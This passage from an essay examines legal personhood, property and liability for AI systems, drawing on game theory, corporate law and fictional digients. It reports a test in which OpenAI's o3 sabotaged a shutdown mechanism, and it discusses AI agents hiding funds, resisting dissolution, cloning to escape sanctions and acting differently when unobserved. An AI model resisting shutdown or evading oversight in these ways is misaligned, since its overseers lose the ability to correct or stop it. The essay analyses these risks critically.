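| **Humans keep the peace** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Humans attack** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent it scores 7 instead of 5, and against an attacker it scores 2 instead of 0. So both attack and score 2, when each could have scored 5 if both had stayed peaceful.

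If AI systems can own things and make contracts that courts will enforce, they might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. If trade adds 10 to each side's payoff for as long as both keep the peace, peace is worth 15 to each. A surprise attack still brings only 7, so it is no longer the best response to a peaceful opponent.

With these numbers, attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so trade will keep the peace only if each side expects the other not to attack. Humans must also still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may be true for longer than many people expect, even if AI systems become better at everything. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But this doesn't guarantee him a decent wage.

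Salib and Goldstein think it would help less to give AI systems a simple right not to be switched off. Humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems became more powerful, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other either, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue.

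### Copies, thin capital and shared faults

AI entities differ from ordinary companies in ways that could make their property poor protection for anyone else. One economic problem, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), is that these entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a company with €1 million runs 100 delivery robots, and one causes an accident that costs a pedestrian €200,000. The company can pay in full. But if its owner had split it into 100 companies, each with one robot and €10,000, the pedestrian could get only €10,000 from the company responsible.

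Arbel and colleagues think the cost and inconvenience of running so many companies would discourage this. They add that courts can already make owners pay personally if a company has far too little capital or is a cover for fraud. That would help the pedestrian, but a human would again be answering for the robot.

Copying could also help a wrongdoer escape. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that clones itself under a new name to a "phoenix company", which abandons its debts and starts again as a new business. They suggest recording which agent created which, and putting new agents on probation if they come from a sanctioned operator. They also worry about a market in human identities, in which poor people would sell theirs to AI systems, which would use them to evade sanctions.

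Many entities may also run on the same model and share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 entities has a 1 per cent chance every year of doing €100,000 of damage. If their failures are unrelated, about ten will fail each year, costing €1 million, and a shared insurance fund of €2 million will nearly always be enough. If all the failures come from one fault in the model, all 1,000 will fail together about once a century, costing €100 million. The average yearly cost is the same, but the fund can pay only 2 per cent of the €100 million.

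Capital requirements may not help. One standard for insurers requires them to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5 per cent of years. A shared fault with a 1 in 250 chance of appearing in any year would fall outside that standard, so making it four times rarer would not reduce the capital anyone had to hold. Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if the law added together all the entities under common control and made developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models. Developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the entities' owners could not pay. This seems right, because a developer is usually in the best position to find and repair a fault that every copy shares. But then giving AI systems their own money would not relieve their makers of much responsibility.

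The proposals also give AI systems a reason to protect themselves. If Helen's agent behaves well to avoid losing its fund, it has the same reason to hide the fund or to stop her from closing it down. Arbel and colleagues report a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told they would never run again.

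The defenders argue that this motive doesn't depend on owning property, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Arbel and colleagues hope that AI systems in an A-corp would come to care more about the company's survival than their own, and so would not mind a human shutting down one copy while the company kept its property and contracts. They admit that this is not a complete solution. Caring more about the company might also make the AI systems together more determined to resist its dissolution.

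### Freedom that grows with trust

Parents usually let a child walk to the shop alone before they let her take a train across the country. Helen could treat her agent the same way. At first it might only recommend when to open a sluice. Later it could open the small ones, and after two summers without trouble it could run the whole system. If it then flooded Ravi's barn, she could go back to approving every decision.

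Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies a similar idea to AI development as a whole. It asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase, because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. They could have more freedom as trust grows. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under it, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

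Under either document, Helen's agent should leave the sluice shut if she tells it to, even if it thinks she is wrong. But anyone who offers an AI system more freedom later has the difficult task of explaining how the system could earn it. Marco was right that agreement is a bad test, since an agent that always agreed with Helen might just have learned what she liked to hear. Helen would learn more from what the agent did when it disagreed. If it objected openly, gave good reasons and then left the sluice alone, she would have some evidence of both understanding and restraint. Even so, the agent might behave differently when it thought nobody was checking.

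Trust is also hard to transfer. If the developer replaced the model behind the agent, the new model would start with permissions that the old one had taken two summers to earn. Helen would be wise to limit the new model to the small sluices at first, as she did with the old one.

It also matters who decides when an AI system has earned more freedom. A 17-year-old girl will legally become an adult at 18 even if her parents think she isn't ready. Derek wishes the law set an age of majority for digients, because without one the decision is entirely his. A developer is even less impartial than Derek. It may profit from a model's work as long as the model has no claims of its own, and it may also profit from declaring the model trustworthy too soon, so that customers stop paying people to supervise it. If the developer breaks a promise of future freedom, the model cannot go to court.

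Developers who make such promises should therefore say in advance what evidence would count, and let outsiders examine it. They and their customers should also pay for the mistakes a system makes while it is still proving itself. When Jax damages his robot body and a wall by trying a cartwheel, Ana expects to pay for both. Ravi never agreed to let Helen's agent practise on his land, so he should not have to pay for any damage it does while learning.

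### Making something that can suffer

Losing a permission might not seem like much of a punishment if the agent felt nothing about it. Sparrow argued that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer, and that punishing such a machine would wrong it if it turned out to be innocent. This is a problem for anyone who hopes machines will take over both dangerous work and the responsibility for it. An army wants robot pilots partly because nobody dies when the enemy shoots one down. If it made them able to suffer so that courts could punish them, it would again be exposing beings who could be wronged to enemy fire.

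Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that people should not build any machine to which they would owe something. She thinks robots should remain property, and that humans should answer for what robots do. On her view, Sparrow's paradox does not need a solution, because nobody should build a machine that people could punish.

Parents also create beings who can suffer, and most people don't think that is wrong, but parents don't have children in order to have somebody to punish. A child can enjoy her life too, and her parents normally hope she will suffer very little. Suppose engineers could choose between two agents that understood equally well why it was wrong to flood Ravi's barn and were equally good at putting it right, but only one of them would be miserable if a court locked it up. It would be cruel to choose that one because it would be miserable. The engineers could deter, correct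 and reproach the other agent too, so all they would gain is the possibility of retribution. Even someone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer need not want to create more beings who can deserve to suffer.

The argument is different if Véliz is right that nobody can understand why it is wrong to hurt people without some experience of pain. Engineers who wanted an agent with moral understanding would then have to give it feelings, but so that it could understand morality rather than so that it could be punished. Since Véliz thinks limited experience of pleasure and pain is enough, they would have no excuse for giving it more pain than that. They would also have duties towards it from the beginning, long before it was ready to have duties itself.

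Creating a being that can suffer is a more serious decision than having a child if the being can be copied, because a creator who loses control of the files may have made thousands and be unable to protect any of them. Blue Gamma built safeguards called circuit-breakers into its digients, but Ana knows that a buyer could disable them and resell the digients as torture victims. Another company already markets a torture chamber that uses public-domain digients.

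### Rights and an off-switch

People might need to stop an AI system even if it could be wronged. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that, at least in American law, rights for AI would not get in the way of stopping it. The paper names Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who worry that they would.

In earlier work, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compared three legal categories for AI: an object, a fictional person such as a company, and a non-fictional person such as a human being. An off-switch is no great problem for a fictional person, because a state that creates a company can also dissolve it. The difficult case is an AI system with the same kind of standing as a human being, including something like a right to continue existing. For that case, the argument in *AI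 Rights with an Off-Switch* runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have a right to life and security, and states must protect them from dangerous AI systems as well as from one another.
2. The law already lets states restrict people's liberty for the sake of public safety, for example through quarantine or detention before trial.
3. Switching off an AI system while saving its weights (the numbers set by its training) and its current state is reversible, so it is more like quarantine than execution.
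4. The law could therefore require an off-switch even in an AI system with fundamental rights, provided that its use was subject to fair procedures and regular review.

Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon also think a system with rights might be easier to switch off in practice, because it would have less reason to resist. They don't want rights for current systems, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would deserve them. Their proposal is a fallback, and a ban on building such systems could still be the first choice.

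Their comparison with quarantine helps because quarantine implies no blame. Doctors can isolate a man with a dangerous infection even if he has done nothing wrong, and they need not ask whether he understands morality or deserves to suffer. People could likewise stop a dangerous AI system without first deciding whether it was fit for responsibility.

Unlike quarantine, suspension may never end. When the digients' owners discuss suspending them until they can raise the money to move them, Derek warns that suspensions tend to become permanent. Ana has never heard of anyone restarting a digient after more than six months. Storing an AI system may be cheap, but if its owner has a newer one, perhaps nobody will want to restart it. A right to have one's files saved would do little good unless the reviewers could order a restart and make someone pay for it.

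An off-switch also leaves open what people may do to the system while it is off. Blue Gamma rolls all its digients back by three days because one of them has learned to swear, and they forget the first time they rolled down a hill. A rollback is less severe than deletion but more severe than a pause, and retraining might change an AI system's values much more deeply. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses "patchy rights" for systems whose status is uncertain. For example, they might be free to travel but have no right to own property, or have full protection against assault and murder but no right to privacy. People could pause or modify them much more readily than an ordinary adult, but only through an official process.

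He thinks this is more workable than scaling every right to the probability that the system is a person. Suppose that probability is 15 per cent, and the penalty for cheating a person out of £100 is £600. The penalty for cheating the AI system out of the same amount would be £90, leaving the cheat with a profit of £10.

Alexander and Simon's suggested criteria for full personhood are more doubtful. They suggest that, besides reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and consciousness, personhood might require a strong inclination to act morally and the ability to make and keep promises, though they leave open which criteria are necessary. It makes sense to require good character before giving an AI system power. But requiring it for personhood would exclude a system that fully understood why an act was wrong and did it anyway, and that is the system we would have most reason to blame. Hart's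 drunken captain behaved disgracefully and was still a person. If such a system could suffer, it could also be wronged, however badly it behaved.

### Who answers in the meantime

Until AI systems can be held responsible for what they do, somebody else has to be, and the case for holding developers responsible is stronger than the case for holding parents responsible for their children. Marco points out that he likes what he likes because Blue Gamma made him that way. Parents influence their children, but developers can choose a system's desires, test it in thousands of simulated situations before release, and recall every copy if one misbehaves. Developers also sell their systems' services to strangers, which parents don't usually do with their children's. German law may excuse parents who supervised a child properly, but it still seems better for a developer that took reasonable care to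 bear the loss than for Ravi to bear it.

If AI systems have no standing, Helen and the developer must pay him in full, however capable the agent becomes. If the agent has its own fund, the money can come from there first, but Helen and the developer should still cover the rest. Under an arrangement based on trust, they might hand over some of the burden as the agent proves able to carry it, but they should not do so merely because it can write a convincing apology.

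Even if an agent were fully fit for responsibility, the people behind it could still be responsible too. Arbel and colleagues note that when an employee injures someone at work, both the employee and the employer can be liable. If the developer knowingly sold a faulty agent, the developer would be to blame for that, whether or not the agent was also to blame for the flood.

The same is true of Derek. He asks Marco several times whether he really wants to go to Binary Desire, and Marco says yes. But the Marco who consents will stay at home, and a copy will live with the result. If the copy regretted it, he could fairly complain to Derek, who knew more about the world than Marco did and could have refused to sign.
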